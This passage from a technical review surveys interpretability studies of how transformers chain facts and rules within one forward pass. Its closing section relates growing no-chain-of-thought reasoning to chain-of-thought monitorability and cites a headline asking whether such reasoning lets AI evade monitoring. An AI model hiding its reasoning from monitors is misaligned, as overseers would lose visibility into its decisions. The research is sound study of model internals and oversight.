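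Probes at the last position identified the current node's children with an F1 of 0% after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. Their F1 for identifying which of those children are leaves was 49.71% after layer 5 and 95.76% after layer 6. These results fit the timing of the proposed rule.

Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the causal scrubbing on paths of all lengths, but left unchanged whatever the last two heads received from the registers and the children's positions. This time the model kept most of its performance. This shows that the information needed for long paths comes through those connections. The result is much weaker evidence about what the heads do with that information, because the test left unchanged the connections whose role was in question.

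### What remains unexplained

The main open question is how the model merges partial paths. Brinkmann and colleagues show that the registers hold these paths and that disturbing the registers affects the model's output, but they don't identify the weights that recognize a shared node and join two paths. Maltoni and Ferrara also list this as unsolved. For the deduction head in layer 2, Brinkmann and colleagues could multiply out the matrices to see which parent tokens match which child tokens. Feedforward networks made this impractical in later layers, so the evidence there comes from the swaps.

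The analysis also covers only one order of facts. The model trained on shuffled lists, but the detailed tests used lists that start with the leaves and end at the root. In these lists, each step up the tree leads to a later fact. A register can only use facts that come before it, which may be why the useful registers in the published examples are near the end of the list. If the list started at the root, everything above a fact would come before it, and each child's position could climb all the way to the root by itself. Brinkmann and colleagues say their preliminary observations of other orders suggest similar mechanisms with different registers. The study doesn't test the propagation rules' predictions about order, which are their most specific ones.

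Brinkmann and colleagues describe the trees as a uniform random sample, but Maltoni and Ferrara found that the code built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order. As a result, a parent off the path always had a smaller number than its child. A fact such as 9→4, where the parent has the larger number, therefore showed that 9 was on the path.

Models can exploit this bias. Maltoni and Ferrara trained one to answer only whether the goal could still be reached from the root after they had removed one fact. It scored 80–90% on the original kind of tree but only 50–60% after they corrected the bias, when guessing would score 50%. The bias was not necessary for the path-writing task. Their 99.9% comes from corrected trees, and they report that the findings about backward chaining held up. However, they used inspection and decoding, so the figures from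 interventions still come from the original model and its biased trees.

### Direction and written steps

If the network climbs because each node has only one parent, a shallow model should find it easy to write the path from goal to root and hard to write it from root to goal. Maltoni and Ferrara tested this with a two-layer model without feedforward networks. It reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the training data when writing from goal to root, but only 54% after 50 passes when writing from root to goal. Going up the tree takes only one look-up per forward pass, as in chain of thought on jumbled facts.

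Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove a similar result for a simplified transformer with a single layer. Each fact enters the network as one vector with the parent in one half and the child in the other, so no earlier layer has to join them. Write $a_i$ for the vector of node $i$ and $B$ for the matrix that the model learns. The score between the child in a fact and the current node should be

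$$a_i^{\mathsf T}B\,a_j=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } i=j\\ 0 & \text{if } i\neq j.\end{cases}$$

Such a matrix exists whenever the node vectors are linearly independent. As $\alpha$ grows, all the attention goes to the fact whose child is the current node, and the model outputs the parent in that fact next. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution and that the solution works on new trees.

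To produce the path from root to goal, their model needs two heads and must first write out the climb from goal to root. One head finds the next node, and the other tracks whether the climb has reached the root, at which point the model starts reversing the path. Brinkmann and colleagues' model used its layers to make the climb instead of writing it out. The proof shows that training can produce backward chaining, at least with this input format, but it doesn't cover registers or merging.

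### Learning to make the first choice

Other tree-like tasks are surprisingly hard to learn. In the path-star task, several arms of equal length start from one node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. The only choice is which arm to take. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails on this task even with graphs of nine nodes, because the model picks an arm at random.

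The difficulty comes from how language models are trained. When the model learns to predict a node, it sees the correct nodes that come before that node. It can therefore predict every node after the first by looking up one fact, and only the first node requires it to learn to trace an arm back from the target. Frydenlund made the task learnable by mixing arms of different lengths, or by training on trees that branch repeatedly and testing on stars. Both changes supply shorter versions of the same problem. The causal mask also makes the task harder. When the facts of each arm appeared in order, though mixed with those of other arms, models could learn the task without other changes. None of the remedies worked well for larger graphs.

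Brinkmann and colleagues' random trees already contain these shorter problems, because a path can branch at any distance from the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara saw the effect during training. After one pass through the data, their model was much more accurate on nodes near the goal than on distant ones, and the whole paths it got right were short. The difference then levelled out. Writing the path seems to help mainly by giving the model easy problems to learn from.

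### Beyond trees

A deduction head relies on finding one parent. If a node had three parents, the head would split its attention among three facts, and the last position would receive a mixture of them. Climbing further would mean following every branch at once. A network could do this by storing sets of nodes, but the causal scrubbing supports a different method, in which the network follows a single chain. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out that directed graphs can also contain cycles and dead ends. A step-by-step search of such a graph has to remember where it has been and decide when to turn back, whereas a climb from the goal in a tree never has to turn back.

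The main climb also needs a goal to start from. The jumbled-facts task has no goal, but each of its tokens leads to only one next token, so a model can go forward from the query token without choosing. In both tasks, the serial chain runs in the direction that leaves only one possible next step. Backward chaining may therefore be a response to the structure of the problem rather than a general tendency of transformers. Training the same architecture on a mixture of both tasks would test this directly, by showing whether the same heads learn to follow facts in either direction.

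## Rules with several premises: the effect of depth and of the causal mask

In a chain or a graph, each reasoning step needs only one fact, but many deductions need several things to be true at once. A Horn clause is a rule with any number of premises and one conclusion. For example, A ∧ C → B means that B is true if A and C are both true. The letters now stand for propositions, and a fact such as A→B becomes a rule with one premise.

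Suppose that a problem gives A and C as true and contains these rules:

$$A\wedge C\to B,\qquad B\to D,\qquad B\wedge D\to G,\qquad D\wedge E\to F$$

Forward chaining applies every rule whose premises are all established, adds the conclusions and repeats until nothing new follows. The first round gives B, the second gives D and the third gives G. The last rule never applies, because nothing establishes E.

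A proposition's proof depth is the round in which forward chaining first derives it, so G has a depth of 3 and A, which is given, has a depth of 0. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) defines the depth of a proposition that has no proof, such as F, as the number of rounds until nothing new follows, which here is also 3.

### Why a value set is not enough

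Under the propagation rules, each position collects tokens in a value set. This is enough for a chain, where a position can reach any token further along. But suppose the only rule is A ∧ C → B. A position that holds A would match this rule and collect C and B. Its value set would be {A, B, C} whether or not C is given, although B follows only if C is given. So the network must also record which propositions are established, and accept a conclusion only when all its premises are established.

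Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed how a transformer could apply rules with several premises. They chose weights by hand for BERT, a language model in which every position can attend to every other. A single position stores a whole rule, with up to three premises, a conclusion, and a number for the truth value of each. In every layer, three attention heads look up one premise each. Each head uses same-token matching to find a rule or given fact with that premise as its conclusion, favours those already established, and copies the truth value.

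An established premise ends up with a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other premise with a value between 0 and 0.2. The feedforward network adds the three values to get $s$ and computes the conclusion's truth value:

$$r=10\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.4)\big]$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Three established premises add up to at least 2.4, which gives $r=1$. If one is missing, the sum is at most 2.2, which gives $r=0$. Rules with fewer than three premises get dummy premises that are always true.

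Many rules can apply in the same layer, but each layer completes only one round of forward chaining. With this construction, an $n$-layer model can therefore handle proofs up to depth $n-2$. The 12-layer version solved every problem up to depth 10.

Pointer doubling is hard to extend to rules with several premises. Joining A→B to B→C gives A→C, which still has one premise, but joining A ∧ C → B to B ∧ D → G gives A ∧ C ∧ D → G, which has three. Vompa and Tammet call this rule synthesis and note that the number of joined rules can grow exponentially. Horn-clause deduction is also P-complete, so a method for solving all such problems in very few parallel rounds would do the same for every problem that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible. The exponential reach that transformers can achieve on chains therefore probably doesn't extend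 to Horn clauses in general.

### Results by proof depth, problem size and number of layers

A trained model doesn't necessarily learn the solution that Zhang and colleagues built. They generated problems in two ways. Rule-Priority (RP) draws random rules and givens, then works out the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first decides which propositions are true, then adds rules that fit. A BERT model trained on RP problems scored 95.5% on new RP problems of depth 6 but only 57.3% on LP problems of the same depth, where guessing gives about 50%. The model had relied partly on the number of rules, since a proof is more likely when there are more rules.

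Vompa and Tammet used the same generators to train models based on the Llama 3 architecture. Their standard model has eight layers, four heads per layer and a hidden dimension of 256. Labels added to the token vectors mark each token as a given, a premise, a conclusion or the query. They trained the models on RP problems with up to 30 propositions, proof depths up to 6 and one to three premises per rule, and tested them on problems with up to 60 propositions and depths up to 12. The model had to decide whether the query was provable, either in a single pass or after writing out the conclusions it derived.

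The models in the table have no feedforward networks, so they cannot combine premises in the way Zhang and colleagues proposed and must do so through attention and the rescaling of vectors between layers. The table shows percent accuracy on LP problems after the changes to training and attention described below.

| Layers | Answer | Up to 30 propositions, depth 0–6 | Up to 30, depth 7–12 | Up to 60, depth 0–6 | Up to 60, depth 7–12 |
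|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | direct | 85.7 | 62.7 | 80.9 | 55.4 |
| | written steps | 97.4 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 60.8 |
| 32 | direct | 99.6 | 72.0 | 97.5 | 59.7 |
| | written steps | 99.8 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 71.3 |
| 128 | direct | 100.0 | 93.2 | 98.9 | 78.0 |
| | written steps | 99.9 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 83.0 |

Greater proof depth lowered accuracy more than additional propositions did. At the proof depths used in training, adding layers closed the accuracy gap between answering directly and writing out the steps. With up to 30 propositions, models answering directly needed 48 layers on LP problems and 16 on RP problems to come within one percentage point of those writing out the steps at every depth up to 6.

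Vompa and Tammet conclude that written steps remain necessary for proofs deeper than those in training. This holds for the LP problems, but on RP problems with up to 60 propositions and depths of 7 to 12, the 128-layer model scored 88.9% without written steps and 81.0% with them.

Extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement. A model with eight layers, 16 heads and a hidden dimension of 1,024 has about as many parameters as the 128-layer model, but its direct answers to the easiest group of LP problems were only 90.6% correct. Training the standard model four times as long raised its score only from 85.7% to 87.2%. Still, forward chaining needs only about one layer per round, so whatever the models learned uses layers much less efficiently than the hand-built solution.

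### Heads in place of layers

On a simpler task, extra heads can make up for missing layers. Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, trained BERT models on chains of one-premise rules. Each input has six jumbled rules and a letter for each end of the chain, and the model must decide whether the rules allow two steps from each end or only one. 97% of the models with two to six layers and one to six heads per layer learned the task. Single-layer models needed 48 heads to pass 99% accuracy.

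A single layer cannot use the result of one look-up to make another. Pirozelli and Cozman suggest that heads instead detect particular rules and that the feedforward network has learned which combinations form a valid chain. They estimate that, with 26 letters, a network would need to learn at least 422,500 combinations for two steps and 274 million for three. This would explain why none of their models generalized to three steps.

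However, some of the three-layer models scored up to 93% with a letter that never appeared in training, where guessing gives 50%. A model that only stored combinations should fail on such a letter, so these models must have done some more general matching. Qin and colleagues also trained three-layer models that take three steps almost perfectly, so the failure at three steps doesn't reveal a general limit on transformers.

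### Three changes that made direct answers work

Vompa and Tammet did not get their results from more layers alone. Before any changes, their eight-layer model answered only 56.8% of the easiest LP problems correctly without written steps. They also tested open-weight language models with about 30 billion parameters. Without written steps, these models did no better than chance on LP problems of depth 2 or more. With written steps, one of them, Qwen 3, scored over 90%.

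One change was to add *paired examples* that look alike but have opposite answers. In the problem at the start of this section, G is provable. If E→D replaces B→D, G is no longer provable, although the number of rules and the number of times G occurs stay the same. A model that bases its answer on either number gets one of the two examples wrong. In the RP data, adding the pairs reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

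Another change was *two-way attention* within the problem statement (the givens, rules and query). Every position there can attend to every other, as in BERT, while the causal mask still applies to the model's output.

The third was *joint training* on direct answers and written steps. Each training sequence contained the problem, the direct answer and the written steps, and a mask hid the answer and the steps from each other. The model therefore could not copy the direct answer from the steps, and training on the steps could improve the direct answer only through the shared weights. Putting the direct answers and the steps in separate training examples worked about as well.

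Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models with every combination of the three changes, with and without feedforward networks, to measure the contribution of each change. The table gives each change's average gain in percentage points on LP problems with up to 30 propositions. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the gain across pairs of models that differ only in that change.

| Change | Direct, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 0–6 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
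|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 18.9 ± 8.4 | 5.3 ± 4.6 | −0.8 ± 6.3 | −2.1 ± 9.4 |
| Two-way attention | 8.4 ± 7.1 | 2.8 ± 2.5 | 6.0 ± 4.9 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Paired examples | 7.1 ± 3.0 with joint training, −0.6 ± 7.8 without | 9.2 ± 2.3 with joint training, 2.2 ± 2.0 without | 3.7 ± 4.3 | 7.1 ± 7.0 |

Joint training made the largest difference to direct answers within the training depths, raising accuracy in all eight pairs by 7 to 34 points. With the other two changes but without joint training, adding layers did not raise direct accuracy, which was 66% with eight layers, 54% with 16 and 62% with 32.

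Without joint training, paired examples lowered direct accuracy on RP problems within the training limits by 27.5 ± 14.6 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that removing the shortcuts left these models with nothing they could learn. Because the pairs also double the training data, they repeated the comparison with equal amounts. The gain on LP problems was 8.2 ± 6.4 points over three runs, which suggests that the extra data is not the reason for the gain but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

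### Does the causal mask make the order of facts matter?

Qin and colleagues claim that fact order matters because of the causal mask, and the gain from two-way attention is relevant to that claim. Under their rules, removing the mask never reduces the information at a position. In their four-step task, the position for C→D could then receive information from both neighbouring facts wherever they were, so the gap between favourable and unfavourable orders should disappear.

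The Vompa and Tammet result is consistent with this but is only indirect evidence. They shuffled the rules and compared average accuracy with and without the mask. They did not measure whether the mask made some orders harder than others, or whether two-way attention removed the difference. Their task also involves rules with several premises, and their model outputs "provable" or "unprovable" instead of the token at the end of a path. Order matters in Qin and colleagues' model because its three layers are too few to take four steps one at a time, whereas Vompa and Tammet's model has eight layers for proofs of up to six rounds.

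Two-way attention also helped when the models wrote out their steps, by 6.0 ± 4.9 points. Each pass then has to produce only one new conclusion, and the position that produces it can attend to the whole problem, so the order of the rules should matter much less. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from something else, such as the better representation of each rule that two-way attention lets the model build before it starts to answer.

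The benefit of two-way attention for direct answers also depended on joint training. It averaged 13.9 points in the four pairs with joint training and 2.8 points in the four without. This may be because models without joint training had learned so little that the causal mask made little difference.

*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) cites a study by Xinyun Chen and colleagues in which language models did best when the premises appeared in the order the reasoning needed them. That order differs from the one the propagation rules favour for four steps, because it puts C→D before D→E. Both results show that order matters, but they point to different causes, so the evidence from language models doesn't settle the matter either.

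*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compares prompts that put the context before or after the question and answer options. BERT-Base's average accuracy changed by only 0.36 points, which the paper attributes to two-way attention. But BERT-Base was right only about 21% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose. Flan-T5-Small, which also reads its input with two-way attention, lost 3.5 points when the context came last. The comparison also moved whole parts of the prompt rather than individual facts. Training Qin and colleagues' model without the mask, then testing each fact order separately, would be a much more direct test.

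### What can be decoded from each layer

The number of premises can help show whether a model uses rule synthesis or forward chaining. Extra premises should make rule synthesis much harder, but they add only a few conditions for forward chaining to check. On RP problems of depth 5, four-layer models scored 92% when every rule had one premise and 65% when every rule had three. Eight-layer models scored 98% and 90%. Vompa and Tammet take this as a sign that models use rule synthesis when they have too few layers for forward chaining.

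But two-layer models scored 84% on the one-premise problems, although even a model that doubled its reach with each layer would need at least three layers to reach depth 5. Many correct answers evidently don't require a complete proof, so accuracy alone cannot show which method a model uses.

Vompa and Tammet therefore tried to decode the answer from each layer. This is difficult because a network represents the same information differently from layer to layer, so a probe trained on one layer often fails on the next. They used a method called Procrustes alignment to correct for this. If $H^{(\ell)}$ contains the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $H^{(L)}$ those after the last layer, the method finds the matrix $R$ that minimizes

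$$\big\lVert H^{(\ell)}R-H^{(L)}\big\rVert_F,$$

the overall distance between the two sets of vectors. $R$ may only rotate or reflect the vectors. Vompa and Tammet then apply the model's own readout weights for "provable" and "unprovable" to the rotated vectors. Because they train no separate classifier and a rotation cannot combine premises, the probe is unlikely to be solving the problem itself.

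In the eight-layer model, when rules had one premise, the answer became decodable at the query token after about $\log_2\delta$ layers, where $\delta$ is the proof depth. This fits rule synthesis. When rules had three premises, it took about $\delta$ layers, which fits forward chaining. For a proof of depth 6, that means about three layers for one-premise rules and six for three-premise rules.

They also applied the probe to every token in the problem statement. It identified provable intermediate propositions better in models with more layers. In the example at the start of this section, the probe would mark B and D as provable in such a model, as well as G. Forward chaining would produce this result, whereas joining A→B to B→C gives A→C without establishing B.

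None of this shows that the direct answer depends on those marks. Joint training could also produce them, because the model uses the same problem vectors to write out its steps, which have to include the intermediate conclusions. One could test whether the direct answer depends on the marks by changing B's mark from provable to unprovable and checking whether the answer about G also changes. The timing is also ambiguous, because problems with three premises might take more layers under any method.

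Vompa and Tammet describe their account of the algorithm as an interpretation. Forward chaining doesn't explain why the models needed so many layers, and rule synthesis doesn't explain the marks on intermediate propositions, so they suggest that a model may mix the two. In another experiment, they trained a model that applies a single layer eight times. For proofs of depth 6, the answer was decodable before the sixth repetition on RP problems, but only at the sixth or later on LP problems. The number of repetitions the same weights take to reach an answer can therefore depend on how the problems were generated, even when the proof depth is the same.

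## What has been found inside pretrained language models

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on a single artificial task. A language model trained on ordinary text may solve these problems differently, because it has seen few jumbled lists of facts, has more layers than most such problems need and must handle any question. The matching scores in Phi-3 gave only a hint of what happens in such models, but later studies have used interventions to find out more.

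### A logic problem in Gemma and Mistral

*A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024) studied the pretrained models Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, where "7B" means 7 billion parameters. Each problem has five true-or-false variables. For example, the rules might be "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", with P true, Q false and S true, and the model has to find the value of R. After seeing a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof: P is true, the first rule applies, so R is true.

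The model writes the proof as a chain of thought, but it has to choose the first word, P, in a single pass, before it has written any steps. In that pass, it has to find the rule that ends in R and then a true premise of that rule. Hong and colleagues therefore concentrated on this pass. On problems with "or", whenever the first word was right, so was the rest of the proof. Gemma-2-9B got about 83% of these proofs right and Mistral-7B about 70%. Gemma-2-27B got 86% right on a harder set that also included rules with "and".

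If the question is about T instead of R, the proof should start with S instead of P. Hong and colleagues ran the model on both versions, replaced the output of one attention head at a time in the R run with its output from the T run, and measured how far the model's output shifted from P towards S. Only a few heads had a large effect. The feedforward networks had little effect, except for the one in the first layer, which earlier researchers treated as part of how a model represents its tokens.

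They then replaced each head's query, key and value vectors separately. If replacing the query vector changes the answer, the question determines where the head attends. If only the value vector matters, the head attends to the same place whatever the question, but picks up something different there. In Gemma-2-9B, this led to four groups with 13 heads in total:

| Group | Heads | Layers | Where the heads act | What a typical head attends to |
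|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | 19–23 | the R in the question | the R at the end of its rule (over 85%) |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 20–24 | the colon before the answer | the R in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 4 | 24–26 | the colon | the sentence that gives P as true (about 60%) |
| Decision | 2 | 28–30 | the colon | the word P in that sentence (about 80%) |

The first group finds the relevant rule and stores information about it at the question's R. The prompt continues after that R, so the second group carries the information to the last position, where the model starts its answer. The third group uses that information to find the relevant given, and the fourth picks out the word to write.

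The attention to the *end* of the rule makes sense because of the causal mask. The position of "R" can already hold P and Q, whereas the position of "P" cannot receive anything from "R". A head that matches R with R could then receive the premises in one step, much as a deduction head in the tree model finds a fact by its child and receives the parent. This reading of the attention pattern is plausible, but Hong and colleagues worked mostly with attention and list as a limitation that they did not analyze the vectors themselves.

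### Are thirteen heads enough?

Hong and colleagues tested whether the 13 heads can produce the answer by letting those heads work normally from the question onwards and fixing every other attention head to its output in the T run. Here $\Delta$ is the score of P minus the score of S in a normal run, and $\Delta^{C}$ is the same difference when only the heads in the set $C$ work normally. The ratio $\Delta^{C}/\Delta$ is 1 if the model scores P above S by as much as in a normal run, and −1 if it scores S above P by that amount.

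| Heads working normally | $\Delta^{C}/\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 |

The 13 heads restore nearly all of the normal preference, and removing any group destroys most of it. Few studies of reasoning in a model of this size have such direct evidence. But the test held only attention heads fixed, so the feedforward networks could still respond to the 13 heads' output.

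In another test, Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the two rules, which does not change the answer, and gave the heads the keys from the reordered prompt. A head that finds R by its key should now attend to the wrong rule. The largest effects came from keys used by rule-locating heads, including three of the four in the table. When the researchers changed which givens were true, the fact-processing heads had the largest effects. Both results support the roles of the two groups, using changes independent of the original change.

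Hong and colleagues also conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they do little with the rules and givens until they reach the question. Under the propagation rules, by contrast, every position combines facts as soon as it can, regardless of the question. In the example, the position that gives P as true comes after the rules, so it could match P with the first rule and store R before the question appears.

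The search that found the 13 heads could not have detected work done before the question. The two prompts are identical up to the question, and the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions. Every vector before the question is the same in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing. Where the heads attend is better evidence for laziness. If the model had stored R with the given in advance, the question's R could have matched it there directly, without going through the rule.

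### A larger model and a much smaller one

The other two pretrained models also have the four groups of heads. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they write out the rule later in the proof. Gemma-2-27B has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Swapping these words in the prompt showed that the heads strongly affect the answer. Some of Gemma-2-27B's fact-processing heads also influence the output directly, whereas those in Gemma-2-9B mostly act through the decision heads. The analysis of Gemma-2-27B is only partial because computing power was limited.

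Hong and colleagues had not expected such a clear division of labour, because they had found none in three-layer transformers trained on this problem alone. Those networks mixed the processing of the givens with the writing of the proof, yet they were almost always right, and more accurate than any of the three language models. A linear probe could already recover part of the answer after the second layer, so the networks did not leave all of the work to the third.

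A likely reason is that a three-layer network must start early to finish within its few layers, and by training on a single task it learns what to compute in advance. A language model has layers to spare and can't predict what the question will be. Even if this explanation is wrong, the small models in the earlier sections may not work the same way as a language model that solves the same task, and on this evidence the propagation rules may describe the small models better.

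### Heads that work with roles instead of words

In the logic problem, a model can get a long way by matching a letter with another copy of the same letter. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose a task in which this is not enough. The prompt contains two complete examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third:

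*lamp river lamp, stone cloud stone, glass horse …*

The answer is *glass*, because the pattern is ABA. If the examples were *lamp river river* and *cloud stone stone*, the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be *horse*. The words are random and the examples share none of them, so the model cannot find the answer by looking up what followed *horse* before. Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 95% of these problems right.

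Yang and colleagues propose that the model does so in three stages. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* act at the third word of each complete example. The second *stone* attends to the first because they are the same token, but it mainly receives information about the first one's position in the example. The representation at the third word now contains something like "same as the first word", which the researchers regard as an abstract variable.

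In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the third word of each complete example and use what is recorded there to predict the next variable. In later layers, *retrieval heads* turn this variable back into a word by attending to the first word of the unfinished example, *glass*, and copying it.

Their main test compares two prompts that have the same correct answer but different patterns. Each prompt has two complete examples, of which one is enough to see the idea:

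| Pattern | Complete example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | stone cloud stone | glass horse | glass |
| ABB | cloud stone stone | horse glass | glass |

The complete example ends in *stone* in both prompts. Yang and colleagues took the output of a head at that position in the ABB prompt and put it into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word, nothing should change. If it carries "same as the second word", the model should now answer *horse*, which is wrong for both of the original prompts. They measured the effect by

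$$s=\big(f^*(\textit{horse})-f^*(\textit{glass})\big)-\big(f(\textit{horse})-f(\textit{glass})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's score for a word in the normal run and $f^*$ its score after the replacement.

The predicted shift occurred in early layers at the third words and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the first two kinds of head should be according to the account. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern and swapped only the two words of the unfinished example. The shift then came from later layers. This is close to the ideal experiment, which would predict a specific new answer. But *horse* is the only other word in the unfinished example, so some of the shift could come from general confusion about which of the two words to copy.

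Ablations make that explanation less likely. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result. The averages come from only 20 prompts for the replacements and another 20 for the ablations.

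Yang and colleagues call these heads both necessary and sufficient, using "sufficient" to mean that changing the heads' output changes the answer as predicted. The experiment on Gemma-2-9B was a stricter test of sufficiency, because a small set of heads had to produce the answer while all the others processed a different question.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in the model, scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with a measure of how much a head contributes to *function vectors*, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract, and Llama3-70B seems to carry out an approximate version of the procedure.

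The mechanism does not seem to depend on special architectural features. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports experiments with networks trained from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and there were few rules, the networks first learned a method based on simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training.

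### Guessing between two chains

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the task closest to jumbled facts. In one of its prompts, the model must name the family of a species, given the species' genus and the family that genus belongs to. The names are invented, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

Llama2-7B could follow a chain of statements from a species to its family when the prompt contained nothing else. When Guo and colleagues added a second chain about another species, the probability of the right answer fell by half. The model gave about the same probability to the family at the end of the second chain, so it was guessing between the two. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also failed.

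To find a possible explanation, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on inputs with five two-step chains. Facts from different chains could be interleaved, but each chain's first fact always came before its second. After about 400 training steps, the network was guessing among the ends of the five chains. After about 800, its accuracy rose abruptly and eventually reached 100%.

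The model uses a separate mechanism to guess. For the chain A→B, B→C, layer 1 does the odd-even pairing. In layer 2, the second token of each fact attends equally to all the first tokens before it. In layer 3, the last position attends equally to all the second tokens. Each second token raises its own score and lowers the scores of the first tokens it has collected. B ends one fact and starts another, so its positive and negative contributions cancel out, while C's score stays high because it only ends a fact.

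Guo and colleagues checked this by converting the values that the last position receives directly into token scores. After 400 steps, the value from an end token such as C raised C's score by 7.14. It lowered the scores of middle tokens that came earlier in the input by 1.55, but those of later ones by only 0.02. The account predicts this difference because the causal mask hides the later tokens from C. The network had thus learned to find the ends of chains without following any of them.

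After the abrupt improvement, the query token receives B in layer 2 and uses it to receive C in layer 3. This is the serial reasoning of the buffer mechanism, with one step per layer at the last position. Skipping all the feedforward networks made almost no difference to accuracy, so attention alone produces the answers in this model. The structure in the weights could not show whether this was also true of the original buffer model.

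Guo and colleagues note that the network did not learn the theoretically more efficient method proposed by Sanford and colleagues. But with two steps, that method also needs three layers, so it would have had no advantage here.

The suddenness of the change has a simple explanation. Guo and colleagues reduced serial reasoning to three trainable numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which control the attention in the three layers:

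$$w_1=S(\alpha,N),\qquad w_2=S(\beta w_1,\,2N),\qquad w_3=S(\gamma w_1w_2,\,2N),\qquad S(u,M)=\frac{e^u}{e^u+M}$$

Here $w_1$ measures how well a fact's second token copies its first, $w_2$ measures how well the query token finds B, and $w_3$ measures how well the query token then finds C. The full model's input length is $N=23$. With $\alpha=0$, $w_1$ is only 1/24, so raising $\beta$ by 1 raises the matching score for B by 0.04. Each stage can learn little until the earlier ones work. In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped.

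This shows that serial matching is enough to cause a sudden improvement. Guo and colleagues call this a causal test, but they changed a simplified model rather than the transformer itself.

They then used the small network to predict that the larger Llama2-7B, if it learned serial matching, should be able to ignore any number of distracting chains, even after training with only one. After they fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it answered correctly with high probability when the prompt contained up to five chains in total.

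The prediction was risky, and it succeeded. But the evidence from Llama2-7B comes only from its answers, and any method that really follows the right chain would generalize this way. Similarly, when the model guesses, equal probabilities for two endings show that it can't distinguish them, but they don't show that it cancels out middle tokens as the small network does.

### What current models can do in a single pass

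Llama2-7B dates from 2023, and current models are much better at reasoning without writing out the steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately and produced no hidden reasoning tokens. On a look-up task with up to ten hops, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 63%.

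The same analysis estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-6 Astra, this was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because the model got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable curve, the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with very long tasks and assumed that the model would fail them all. Without these, the estimate from the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours.

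In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on math problems answered without chain of thought. Greenblatt also found that this figure was doubling every nine months. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published newer results in December 2026 in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

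Better general training explains part of the improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) falls. Some changes in architecture also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the input through some of the same layers several times.

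In the September tests, the analysts added meaningless counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of the prompt. With 500 of them, GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to 89%. The tokens contain no intermediate results and add no layers, but they give the network more positions to compute at. These positions may work like the registers in the tree model. On a test of numerical strategy, however, ten such tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

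### Ten hops and 2,047 steps

Under the propagation rules, a model with 12 layers, as many as GPT-2 small has, could always complete

$$2^{11}-1=2{,}047$$

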